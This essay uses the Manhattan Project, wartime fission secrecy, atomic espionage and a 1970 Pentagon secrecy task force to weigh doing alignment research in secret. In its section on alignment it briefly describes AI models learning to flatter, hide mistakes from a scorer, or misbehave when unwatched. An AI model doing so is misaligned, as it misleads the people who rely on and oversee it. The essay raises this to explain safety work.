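# What classified science programs reveal about doing alignment research in secret

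## What is secret research, and why might alignment research be kept secret?

Secret research is scientific or technical work whose results the researchers keep from outsiders. Governments have done it on an enormous scale. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in the United States. The Soviet Union housed its weapons scientists in closed cities that ordinary citizens could not enter. GCHQ and the NSA, the British and American codebreaking agencies, hired mathematicians who could not publish what they found there. Some people now want alignment research, which aims to keep advanced AI systems safe and controllable, to be done in similar secrecy inside a company, a government project or a small private group.

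Closed research is the broad term for research whose results outsiders do not get because of a law, a contract or the researchers' own choice. Its opposite is the open literature, the papers and books that anyone can read, check and build on.

### How governments, firms and scientists keep secrets

Information becomes classified when an authorized official decides that its release would damage national security. The American rules, in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), set three levels: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". The official must be able to identify or describe the harm. A famous example of classified information is the Teller-Ulam design, which makes a hydrogen bomb work. Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, a review of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy,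 repeats his remark that someone could give this ultimate secret away on the back of a napkin.

A clearance is a government's permission to see classified information, given after a background check. Governments can choose how strict to make the check. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, knew that some of his scientists had communist links. He did not equate left-wing politics with disloyalty, and he saw that harsh political tests would hurt the project.

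Under the 2009 order, a cleared person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" the particular information. Dividing a program so that each worker learns only what the job requires is called compartmentalization. Wellerstein guesses that before Hiroshima perhaps 1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's employees knew they were helping to make an atomic weapon.

Declassification is the official release of information that was classified. Days after Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, a technical history of the bomb project. Officials had judged that everything in it was already common knowledge in the field, would soon come out, or was not essential to a country that wanted a bomb. The report sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946. Its avid readers included Soviet scientists, who read it in translation, and American physicists from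 the project, who learned from it what colleagues in other specialties had been doing.

All of this secrecy is required by law, and breaking it can mean prison. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, passing on atomic data with intent to injure the United States could bring a life sentence or the death penalty. The act covered relevant knowledge no matter who produced it, so a physicist with no government job could in principle write down something that was secret from the moment it was written, or "born secret", as it was later called.

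Commercial secrecy is milder and leaks more. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), lists the tools firms use, such as nondisclosure agreements, physical security, in-house production, and pay schemes that discourage people from leaving, but engineers get around them. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter written for document classifiers at the US Department of Energy, cites research by E. von Hippel on how engineers at competing firms help each other with technical problems when the help does not seem crucial to their own firm's advantage and they can expect a favor back.

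Scientists can also keep their results secret without any law requiring it. In early 1940 a few American physicists stopped sending their nuclear fission results to journals, for fear of helping Nazi Germany, but still shared them with other American researchers in the field. Voluntary secrecy like this lasts only as long as everyone who has the result cooperates.

A government AI project could use criminal law to enforce secrecy. A frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, has contracts and locked doors. A small private group also has contracts, but relies mostly on its members' goodwill.

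It also matters what a program hides. Many companies hide only their results, and everyone knows that the laboratory exists and roughly who works there. Hiding the methods and the people as well can protect more, because much of what makes a technology work is practical skill that nobody has written down. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in November 1945 that the Americans ought to keep their practical production methods secret.

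The most extreme step is to hide that the work exists. Franklin Roosevelt did not tell his vice-president, Harry Truman, about the atomic bomb, and near the end of the project Groves counted seven congressmen who officially knew. American agencies may still refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when its existence is classified. This kind of secret is easy to give away. In November 1949 a senator arguing on live television for tighter secrecy blurted out that American scientists were working on a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

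Success can also reveal a secret. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible, which Shapin calls the biggest secret of all. Similarly, a laboratory that announced a working alignment method but withheld the details would still tell its rivals that such a method was possible.

### What alignment research is

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. Checking is hard because developers don't write a modern AI system's behavior line by line. They train the system on enormous amounts of text, then score its answers and adjust it toward the ones that score well. The system can learn something other than what they intended. For example, a model that earns high scores for pleasing answers may learn to flatter, or to gloss over a mistake the scorer won't notice, and from the outside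 this can look a lot like honesty. Some alignment researchers therefore work on better training, others try to read the computations inside the model, and others build tests to catch it misbehaving when it has reason to think nobody is watching. Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* calls the underlying problem of designing AI systems to do what their designers intend the "control problem."

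### Why close it?

The general argument for secrecy starts from the fact that true information can hurt people. In a 2011 paper, Bostrom called this risk an information hazard. He defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is one example. An idea alone can also be hazardous, such as using fission to make a bomb, because a capable reader can work out the details.

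The most distinctive worry for alignment is capability spillover, where a safety result also helps someone build more powerful AI. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. Learning to read a model's internal computations may also show someone how to build a stronger model. Bostrom uses the term "development hazard" for the general case, in which progress in a field produces dangerous capabilities even if there is no particular enemy. Worries like these were part of why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, stopped publishing most of its new research in 2018.

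Misuse is a more direct risk of publishing. A careful study of how users can trick a model out of its safeguards also teaches people how to do it. Publishing can do harm even when every fact in the study is already public, because attackers have a huge number of possible avenues to search and a defender's paper narrows them down. Bostrom observes that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. But clumsy concealment can also reveal that the hidden information is valuable.

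Fear that rivals will copy the work is a weaker reason for secrecy in alignment research than it was in weapons research. A rival who copies a bomb design can build a bomb, but a careless AI developer who copies an alignment method may end up with a safer AI system. Bostrom's openness paper calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't lead to too much openness of other kinds. His worry about rivals concerns algorithms and source code, because sharing them widely tightens the race and removes the leader's option of stopping. Suppose a control method takes six more months to build and test after the AI system works. A developer with a year's lead can take the six months, but one with a few weeks' lead would be overtaken by somebody less careful. The same goes for a safety measure that makes the system run a hundred times slower. So copying is a reason to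 keep alignment work secret mainly when the work also reveals something about capabilities.

Declining to publish does little to stop spying by states. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a great deal of bomb design information from inside the Manhattan Project. A laboratory that takes this threat seriously needs to vet staff, post guards and restrict each person's access to information, and it begins to resemble a government program. Even these measures may protect only a limited lead. In a 2011 paper, Bostrom raises the possibility that a country cannot keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level. If so, racing further ahead would only speed up weapons development on both sides.

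### Why leave it open?

Bostrom also gives a good argument against secrecy. People can fool themselves about how capable their AI system is, but test results correct them fairly often. They get much less of this feedback about safety. A team that badly wants its system to be safe can go on believing that it is for a long time, and outsiders who don't share that wish can help correct the mistake. Bostrom offers this as speculation, without data, but we can test it against the history of secret programs, since they also had to judge their own work.

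Openness may also bring in outsiders who are comparatively more willing to work on safety than a developer's own staff, because safety is a public good and the staff have private reasons to care about performance. Bostrom concedes that openness may have the opposite effect on an exceptionally altruistic group, by letting in less conscientious people. Most groups that want to work in secret presumably consider themselves exceptionally altruistic.

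In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom writes that the best response to a hazard is often to carry on as though it did not exist, because people already invest too little in gathering and sharing information. The paper therefore supports secrecy less than its title suggests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on "secrecy insiders", whose power comes mainly from access to secrets and who so see publication as a danger. The paper ends without choosing between more restriction and a firm commitment to free inquiry.

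People who worry about AI risk have not settled the matter either. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described disagreement both inside and outside the AI safety community over how open AI research should be, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has since argued against secret projects to build human-level AI. Much of the theory also dates from a time when AI research was more open. When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. He thought a project might start open and close later, at the critical stage, though a project that is free to close later cannot credibly promise to share.

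### What secrecy costs and what it buys

History can show how secrecy affects research, though not whether a given alignment result would also advance AI capabilities. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* is a useful source on those effects because it was written for the people who did the classifying.

Its author expects secrecy to slow research, because scientists repeat others' work and miss ideas from neighboring fields. Errors should last longer, because a classified report has few readers, perhaps none with the expertise to find the flaw. Talented scientists should also be harder to recruit. The US Atomic Energy Commission complained in 1949 that many scientists stayed away because they expected to work only on projects they could not publish. The outcomes to look for in each program are how fast research moved, how well errors were corrected, and whether the program attracted talent.

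Secrecy has costs, but it also gives a program lead time and keeps its findings from adversaries. This benefit can be large. German scientists measured inaccurately how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and gave up on using it as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction can keep going. American scientists had the right figure and withheld it. German research would probably have gone much better with that figure, according to *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*.

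If secrecy delays rivals by *d* months and slows the program's own work by *c* months, the program's lead changes by *d* − *c* months, so it shrinks if *c* is larger than *d*. A lead is worth having because it gives the developer time to make the system safe, but if secrecy also slows the alignment work, the developer needs more of that time.

### Why the record is skewed

Nobody can measure *c* and *d* directly, and the cases open to study are unrepresentative because historians see only what governments have released. The 2009 order on classified information, as published by the Information Security Oversight Office, makes historically valuable records public automatically after 25 years, but agencies may exempt information that would impair American code systems or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. These exemptions affect records on codebreaking and nuclear weapons, the two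 fields most useful to study here. Some exemptions last 50 or 75 years, and the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel can approve longer ones.

Declassification is also slow. The order created a National Declassification Center, which had to clear a backlog of more than 400 million pages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reports that the volume of classified material at the Defense Department is rising.

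Failures may stay secret longer than successes. The order forbids officials to classify anything to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, but outsiders can hardly check whether they comply. Shapin quotes the philosopher Sissela Bok's warning that bureaucracies seek secrecy to protect themselves as well as the nation. Successes can also stay secret longer than failures, since a codebreaking method that still works will not be in the archive. But secrecy rules require officials to preserve documents that might otherwise have been shredded, so once a program does open up, its records can be very good.

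The biggest problem with drawing lessons from classified programs is that none ran twice, once open and once closed, so we can't isolate the effect of secrecy. The Manhattan Project succeeded while heavily compartmentalized, but it had also gathered most of the world's experts in its field, so information still moved among the people best able to use it. A closed alignment group would probably include only a fraction of its field's experts, so comparing it to the Manhattan Project would overstate its prospects.

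Only partial comparisons remain, such as the date when an outsider independently found what a closed group already knew, or how a field progressed before and after its research was released. In 1946 the United States decided to release its wartime research on microwave electronics and computers, and in 1970 a Defense Department task force reported that the US lead in both fields had grown significantly as a result. The task force was well informed, but it made this judgment long afterward and could not know how the two fields would have done if the research had stayed secret.

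## What did secrecy cost and protect in the Manhattan Project?

The US Army took over American atomic bomb research in 1942 and had a bomb ready to test in July 1945. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and, at its peak in 1944, employed around 130,000 people, mostly construction workers and plant operators. Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime science for the government, had expected to spend $400 million and to have bombs around the start of 1945. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that Bush had greatly underestimated the cost but was close on the date.

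The work took place at four main sites. The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago studied reactors and plutonium, an artificial element that can fuel a bomb. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can also fuel one. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium in large amounts, and the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapon.

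### How the compartments worked

General Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and applied it well beyond research. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes the rules. Employees worked in small teams and could not inspect or discuss other teams' work. Managers divided the blueprints for the production plants so that nobody with one piece could work out the whole design. Commercial suppliers could not make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several firms. At Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant, officials told workers a plausible but false story about what they were making.

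Scientists had more access, but exchanges between sites were restricted. Nobody could travel from one site to another without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Laboratories that needed to exchange data did so under written agreements. In June 1943 Groves, Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton settled one for Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos and Compton's in Chicago. It allowed only exchanges that would help the work at both places, named the people who could take part, and banned discussion of production reactors, weapons or schedules. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person. Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the terms were too restrictive.

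Secrecy also shielded the project from its own government. Shapin writes that its leaders feared politicians who heard about the bomb might decide it was a boondoggle. When they needed at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year, they briefed a handful of congressional leaders, who promised to get the money through without disclosing its purpose. A year later, Congressman Albert Engel, who had heard rumors of extravagance and waste, asked for more information before he would approve the next budget. The Secretary of War talked him out of objecting on the House floor by promising him a tour. The same arrangement would have protected a failing project just as well, though it looks prudent in hindsight because the bomb worked.

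### The exception at Los Alamos

Oppenheimer had to recruit physicists who hated the idea of working under the Army. His *Letters and Recollections* (1980) summarizes the terms he got in a February 1943 letter from Groves and James Conant, Groves's technical adviser. Oppenheimer would be responsible for security policy in the laboratory, which guaranteed that the military would not control what his scientists told each other. The letter also provided for making the scientists Army officers once large-scale trials began. Robert Bacher, whom Oppenheimer wanted to lead experimental physics, accepted in a letter that also served as his resignation, effective the day the Army took over, which never happened.

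The Los Alamos laboratory opened in April 1943 with a conference, which began with lectures by the theorist Robert Serber on what scientists on the project already knew about how much energy a bomb would release, how much material it needed, and how to bring the pieces together. Most of the audience had been working on parts of the problem and knew the rest only partly, if at all. Oppenheimer had told the physicist Enrico Fermi beforehand that past information was "so highly compartmentalized" that a leisurely discussion would be worthwhile. Serber's lectures then became the manual for new recruits.

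The laboratory then started a colloquium, a regular meeting where scientists with white badges, the highest clearance, heard about progress and problems across the whole laboratory. Groves disliked the principle because he believed that compartments made people "stick to their knitting" and that the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy curiosity. Oppenheimer told him that technical progress required letting scientists talk across specialties, and Groves gave way.

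Oppenheimer secured open discussion among scientists only within Los Alamos. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist from the Westinghouse Research Laboratories, resigned within about six weeks of arriving there. According to the encyclopedia article *Edward Condon*, Groves had objected to a discussion Oppenheimer held with Compton in Chicago, and Condon was upset that Oppenheimer did not stand up to Groves. In his resignation letter, Condon called the security policy's effect on him morbidly depressing and compared the job to an extremely difficult one done "with three hands tied behind your back". He thought he would be more useful to the war effort at Westinghouse.

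Most of his colleagues stayed, and by early 1944 most had accepted the rules as unavoidable. James Franck, a physicist on the project, said in September 1945 that the Army had been unrelenting about secrecy and had needed to be. He added that the country had paid a "stiff price" for it in wasted talent and lost time.

### What the compartments cost

The problem of purifying plutonium shows why scientists at different sites of the bomb project needed to talk to each other. In November 1942, before Los Alamos opened, the chemist Glenn Seaborg wrote to Oppenheimer from Chicago about impurities. Plutonium gives off alpha particles, which knock neutrons out of light elements such as boron, and a stray neutron can set off a bomb too early, so that it fizzles. Seaborg calculated that Oppenheimer's ideal target would allow no more than one part of boron in a hundred billion. Even a target 100,000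 times looser, about one part in a million, would be a formidable chemical problem.

How pure the material had to be depended on how fast the bomb's pieces would come together, which was a question for the designers. They eventually used a much faster method of assembly, which made extreme purity unnecessary. A chemist who knew only the official purity figure would not have known that it could be relaxed. The official figures could also mislead. Oppenheimer told Conant that those in a memo for Groves were based on Groves's own definition of a satisfactory bomb, one with even odds of exceeding 1,000 tons of TNT, and that it would be "wanton" to aim so low.

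At Oak Ridge, withholding information could have killed people. Richard Feynman, who had been a young theorist at Los Alamos, told the story in his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. The physicist Emilio Segrè, visiting from Los Alamos, saw workers moving tanks of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle enriched uranium the same way. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb took and assumed that anything less was safe. Nobody had told them that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily, so a much smaller amount dissolved in water can start a chain reaction. The radiation could kill everyone nearby, even though the solution would not explode like a bomb.

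Scientists at Los Alamos calculated what arrangements would be safe, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain them. If the officers hesitated to let the plant's staff hear the physics, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told. The officers agreed, and the engineers redesigned the plant once they understood the problem. Feynman was a great storyteller recalling events from thirty years earlier, so I would not rely on the dialogue. The danger he described follows from ordinary reactor physics, though, and it is worrying that it was discovered by chance, when someone who knew the physics walked through the plant.

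Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, made the largest charge against compartmentalization. He told a congressional committee after the war that the project could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He said scientists had failed to realize that they could produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb because "the two two's were in a different compartment."

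Szilard was not a neutral witness. Groves recalled in Groueff's *General Leslie Groves's Interview* that Conant had warned him to expect trouble from Szilard, who wanted scientists to run the project and resented Bush and Conant. But the history Wellerstein gave Grace supports part of Szilard's complaint. In 1941 a British committee concluded that the United States could build atomic bombs without great difficulty and sent over a report, but the chairman of the American uranium committee did not share it. The American view was that bombs were probably too hard to build to be worth the effort. That changed only when a British emissary came to find out what had happened to the report and persuaded Bush and others in person.

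The dates fit Szilard's figure surprisingly well. In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in Britain that a bomb would need only a feasible amount of uranium-235. Roosevelt approved a serious American program about eighteen months later, in October 1941. If the field had been open, any physicist could have read their calculation in a journal, and one official could not have held it up.

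Still, eighteen months is better read as an upper limit on the delay than as an estimate of it. The United States was not yet at war in 1940 and might not have paid for enormous factories based on a calculation. Publishing would also have given Germany the calculation. The delay came before Groves took charge, under civilian committees that had adopted strict compartmentalization in June 1940, so it is weak evidence about his system.

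The only check on how much secrecy slowed the project under Groves is a rough comparison with Bush's forecast. The first bomb came about half a year later than Bush had forecast, but many things besides secrecy could explain that. A project with fewer barriers might also have beaten the forecast. Wellerstein calls the forecast's near accuracy something of a coincidence, because the builders did not end up following Bush's plan.

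Groves gave differing accounts of how compartmentalization affected the work. Looking back, he wrote that it had "greatly improved overall efficiency". But *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* quotes his Senate testimony from February 1946, in which he said that a scientist does a better job the more he knows about his own and related fields, and that security had perhaps reduced some scientists' ability to do their best work. He thought the security was worth that loss. The testimony is more believable because in it he admitted a drawback of his own policy.

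### Keeping fission out of the journals

Szilard, who criticized compartmentalization, had also been the first to campaign for secrecy. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share everything with each other but keep it from Germany. *Scientists with a Secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs these events from the participants' papers and interviews.

German chemists discovered uranium fission in December 1938. A chain reaction was possible if each fission released more than one new neutron, and Szilard suggested that physicists might need to hold back results on the question. Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" In February 1939 Szilard made the same suggestion in a letter to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, and promised to cable if his own colleagues agreed on anything. Weeks passed without a cable, and Joliot's team published its finding that fission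 releases neutrons.

Szilard's group tried again at the end of March, just after Hitler's troops had entered Prague. Under the new plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British and American physicists agreed, and so did Niels Bohr, with doubts. Joliot refused. His team believed in open science, feared losing both priority and funding, and found it hard to believe that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. They had also seen an American news release that wrongly implied that someone in Washington had reached their result first.

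On 22 April 1939 the French published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. Within weeks physicists in Britain and Germany had written to their governments, and official research began in both countries. Weart considers the attempt at secrecy a disastrous failure that nearly succeeded. He may overrate what silence could have achieved, because groups in the United States and the Soviet Union measured the neutrons at about the same time.

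The second attempt to withhold papers went better. In 1940 Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would breed a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner had not realized that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. Two Berkeley physicists had not realized it either when they published the first step of the same process that June, which shows a weakness of letting authors decide what to withhold. The protest over their article allowed Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, to organize a review committee. Journal editors sent the committee their fission papers, and it circulated the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates, and *Physical Review* did print withheld papers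 in 1946, as APS News (2024) recounts.

The most valuable secret from this period was how few neutrons carbon absorbs. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured this in the spring of 1940, and the result meant that graphite, which is nearly pure carbon, would work as a reactor's moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually sided with Szilard. German scientists' own figure for carbon's absorption was much too high, so they turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never had enough of it. Weart suggests that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

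Secrecy probably slowed German reactor work, but there is much less reason to think that it prevented a German bomb. In the historian Mark Walker's account, the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle worked out that impurities in the graphite could explain the bad German result, and the army stayed with heavy water because it judged sufficiently pure graphite too expensive. If so, the Germans had a good idea of what they were missing. Fermi's number might have changed their view of whether the purification was worth paying for, but they would still have needed the factories. In 1942 the German leadership decided against an all-out bomb program, which would have taken years and used materials and labor that it needed elsewhere.

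Withholding the measurement of carbon's neutron absorption was worthwhile even if it delayed Germany only modestly, because the Americans who needed the figure had it. On the Allied side, it mainly hurt the British, who followed French refugee scientists in favoring heavy water as a moderator and thought carbon an unlikely choice. Breit's committee kept information from outsiders but let it move among the people doing the work. Groves's compartments also kept it from insiders, which caused most of the known harm.

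Evidence that compartments added protection is harder to find. Project officials uncovered no Axis espionage during the war, but it is unclear how much of that was due to compartments and how much to fences, censorship and a lack of German effort. Soviet spies did get through, and Groves's security forces caught none of those at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, *Why Spy?*, 2015).

### Why the project could afford it

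Groves could ration information because he usually knew in advance who would need it. By late 1942 the physicists had a fairly clear idea of what they had to build, and much of the remaining work was industrial. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, stresses that the scientists' contribution was crucial but only one of many critical parts of the project. A bricklayer at Hanford could do his job without knowing about plutonium. The exploratory work, in which nobody could predict who would need which facts, was concentrated at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer got his exception to the restrictions on sharing information.

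Most of the field's experts worked inside the project, which left few useful critics outside it. In May 1943 Oppenheimer advised the theorist Wolfgang Pauli to stay out of war work, because Pauli was "just about the only physicist in the country" who could keep the rest of the science alive. Oppenheimer also worried that the enemy would infer secret work from his colleagues' absence from *Physical Review*, and the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov did infer it from the lack of publications.

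Secrecy was easier to tolerate for a few years than it would have been indefinitely. The scientists who set up the early secrecy thought it would be temporary, and even military planners expected most of it to end soon after the war. A physicist could lose three years of publications and still have a career, particularly if the papers came out later with their original dates.

Finally, the physicists could check their work by experiment. The test in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 showed that the plutonium bomb worked, and outside reviewers could not have settled the matter better. But the physicists had to rely on calculation for one question they could not safely leave to the test, which was whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Much of alignment research is in a similar position, because an AI system can pass a test without being safe.

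## How long do technical secrets last?

The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Germany but not from the Soviet Union, which had informants at Los Alamos while scientists there were still designing the bomb. Espionage is the most famous way to lose a technical secret, but leaks are more ordinary. Someone who knows the secret tells an outsider, carelessly or on principle. Outsiders can also independently rediscover what a closed group already knows. A secret loses much of its value once outsiders learn that the technology is possible, as they did from Hiroshima, because they can then be sure that looking for it isn't a waste of money.

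Guards, vetting and compartments give some protection against spies and leaks, but they don't stop other people from making the same discovery independently. Rediscovery depends on how many capable people outside the program are working on the same problem.

### What the atomic spies gave away

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled the Nazis to Britain. He was already passing secrets to the Soviet Union when Britain sent him to work on the American project. Ted Hall, the project's youngest physicist, was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944 and offered to spy.

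The Soviet Union received the design of the plutonium bomb twice, from separate spies. The second copy was valuable because it reduced the chance that the design was an American trick. The leaders of the Soviet project had reason to believe that Stalin would have them executed if their first test failed, so they copied the American bomb instead of trying a design of their own.

Soviet spies handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material, including methods of separating uranium and plant designs for Oak Ridge, which was enough to convey a lot of practical engineering. In October 1944 Boris Merkulov, the head of Soviet state security, reported that his agency was still gathering details of uranium work abroad (*Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, 1944). Fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's employees were Soviet spies, but a few well-placed people were enough.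 The open discussion that Oppenheimer won for Los Alamos probably gave them access to more information.

British and American intelligence identified Fuchs only in 1949, by decrypting Soviet cables. The cables also implicated Hall, but the Americans did not prosecute him because they would have had to reveal in court that they could read Soviet cables. For several years, the two governments did not know how much had been stolen, and other programs with no known thefts may also have undetected ones.

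The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway estimated that the Soviets could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which would mean that spying saved them two or three years. The historian Michael Gordin is less sure that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen information so laboriously. He accepts that it removed a lot of uncertainty. Holloway's estimate seems more likely, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but it is still an informed guess.

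On that figure, the American monopoly on the bomb would have lasted six or seven years without spies. This overstates how long the knowledge would have stayed secret, since Soviet engineers also needed years to find uranium and build reactors. Espionage also weakened the control of materials. The Western allies had bought up most of the high-quality uranium ore, which made a uranium-235 bomb slow and expensive for the Soviet Union, but the stolen plutonium design offered a way around the shortage.

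Two years can matter a great deal. John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, historians of Soviet espionage, argue that Stalin backed North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he thought his new atomic bomb would deter the Americans from intervening.

### Flerov's missing papers

In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron hitting them. American physicists would normally have responded quickly to such a result, but they published no response.

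Two years later Flerov was a junior officer in the Red Army. According to a popular account, Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he got hold of recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and that their governments had classified the research. He wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet scientists resume their own nuclear research and, according to the Nuclear Museum, also wrote to Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who became the Soviet project's scientific director.

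Flerov was right, but his letter alone did not start the Soviet bomb program. The Wilson Center's introduction to a later letter by Kurchatov credits both pressure from Soviet scientists and intelligence reports about the Anglo-American project. The program Stalin approved around the end of 1942 was small, and Kurchatov was still pleading for proper support well into the war. The missing papers did have some influence. Igor Golovin, one of Kurchatov's associates, called the lack of any American response "one of the foundations" of the Soviet belief in an American bomb, as quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog.

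By then the possibility of a uranium chain reaction was hardly a secret. In February 1941 the physicist Maslov (1941) argued in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* that recent papers, most of them published abroad, pointed to a workable one. The American physicists who stopped publishing in 1940 could still hide valuable numbers, such as carbon's neutron absorption, but not the idea. And because they stopped all at once, an attentive reader could see which subject had become important. A company that regularly publishes one kind of AI research and abruptly stops gives its competitors a similar clue.

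### The 1970 Task Force on Secrecy

The Pentagon's scientific advisers once tried to put numbers on how long secrets last. In late 1969 the Defense Science Board (1970) set up a Task Force on Secrecy, chaired by the physicist Frederick Seitz. The other members were Alexander Flax, William McLean, William McMillan, Marshall Rosenbluth, Jack Ruina, Robert Sproull, Gerald Tape and Edward Teller, co-inventor of the Teller-Ulam design. They consulted the director of the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, the physicists Luis Alvarez and Eugene Wigner, and Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program. Many of these people had worked on secret weapons.

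The Pentagon asked the task force how long it could expect classified information to stay unknown to potential enemies. The task force answered that "one may guess" that tightly controlled information will stay secret for perhaps five years on average, but that nobody should rely on more than one year for vital information. In his covering memo, Seitz said classified information was unlikely to stay secret for as long as five years, and that one year was a more reasonable assumption.

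These were expert judgments. The task force did not compile a list of secrets and record when each one got out. It supported its view by saying that neither Britain nor China was "long delayed" in developing hydrogen bombs, despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. Whether they were depends on the date one counts from. Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957 and China in 1967, five and fifteen years after the first American test. China needed less than three years after its first atomic bomb, but France, which the task force did not mention, needed more than eight. So secrecy about an idea that can be stated briefly may have delayed a competent nuclear power for years.

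Other cases vary just as widely. Outsiders rediscovered GCHQ's public-key cryptography within a few years. They took more than fifteen years to publish differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers that American codebreakers already knew. Wartime patent secrecy also seems to have kept inventions out of public view. Five years is a reasonable middle value for this record. The one-year figure makes more sense as advice to planners, who should not make a country's safety depend on a secret lasting longer than that.

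The task force had firmer views about what to keep secret. It thought secrecy was most useful near design and production, for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, and least useful in research. A sophisticated group can reproduce a research result once it decides the effort is worthwhile, while classification slows research at home. The task force suspected that classification sometimes kept information from America's friends more effectively than from its enemies. It cited the wartime electronics and computing research that the United States released in 1946, as well as nuclear reactors, where progress sped up remarkably after declassification in the mid-1950s. It also doubted that transistors would have developed so well in secret. These examples suggest that openness helps research, though all three fields also had large commercial markets drawing people in.

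The task force proposed cutting the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps as much as 90 percent. Officials would classify fewer things, for shorter periods, and justify each decision in writing. At the time, much Top Secret technical material took twelve years to become public. The task force wanted automatic release after one to five years, with extensions only on clear evidence. Guards and clerks could protect the remaining 10 percent more carefully. Some members would have abandoned secrecy altogether, but the group agreed that the country would not accept this.

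The task force wanted strict limits on high-level military plans, since publishing them would not speed up any research. But it was wary of "special access" programs, which admit only a short list of cleared people, because they leave out experts who might have contributed. It acknowledged that such limits might have been workable in the Second World War, when most of the best scientists already had access.

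The task force gave separate advice on weaknesses in working systems. It considered restricting knowledge of major weaknesses essential, particularly before engineers had finished fixing them, but warned that the restrictions must not stop people from recognizing or repairing them. This is sensible advice for AI developers who find a way around a model's safeguards. It is harder to follow when only a partial fix is available, because the restriction then has no natural end, and the people who might find a better fix may never hear of the problem.

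### Stealing a model and stealing an idea

AI companies have to protect both a model's weights and the ideas behind it. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. The ideas include training methods, design choices and knowledge of what failed. A thief who takes the weights gets a finished product. The ideas would help him more with every model he builds later, though he would still have to pay for computers and data.

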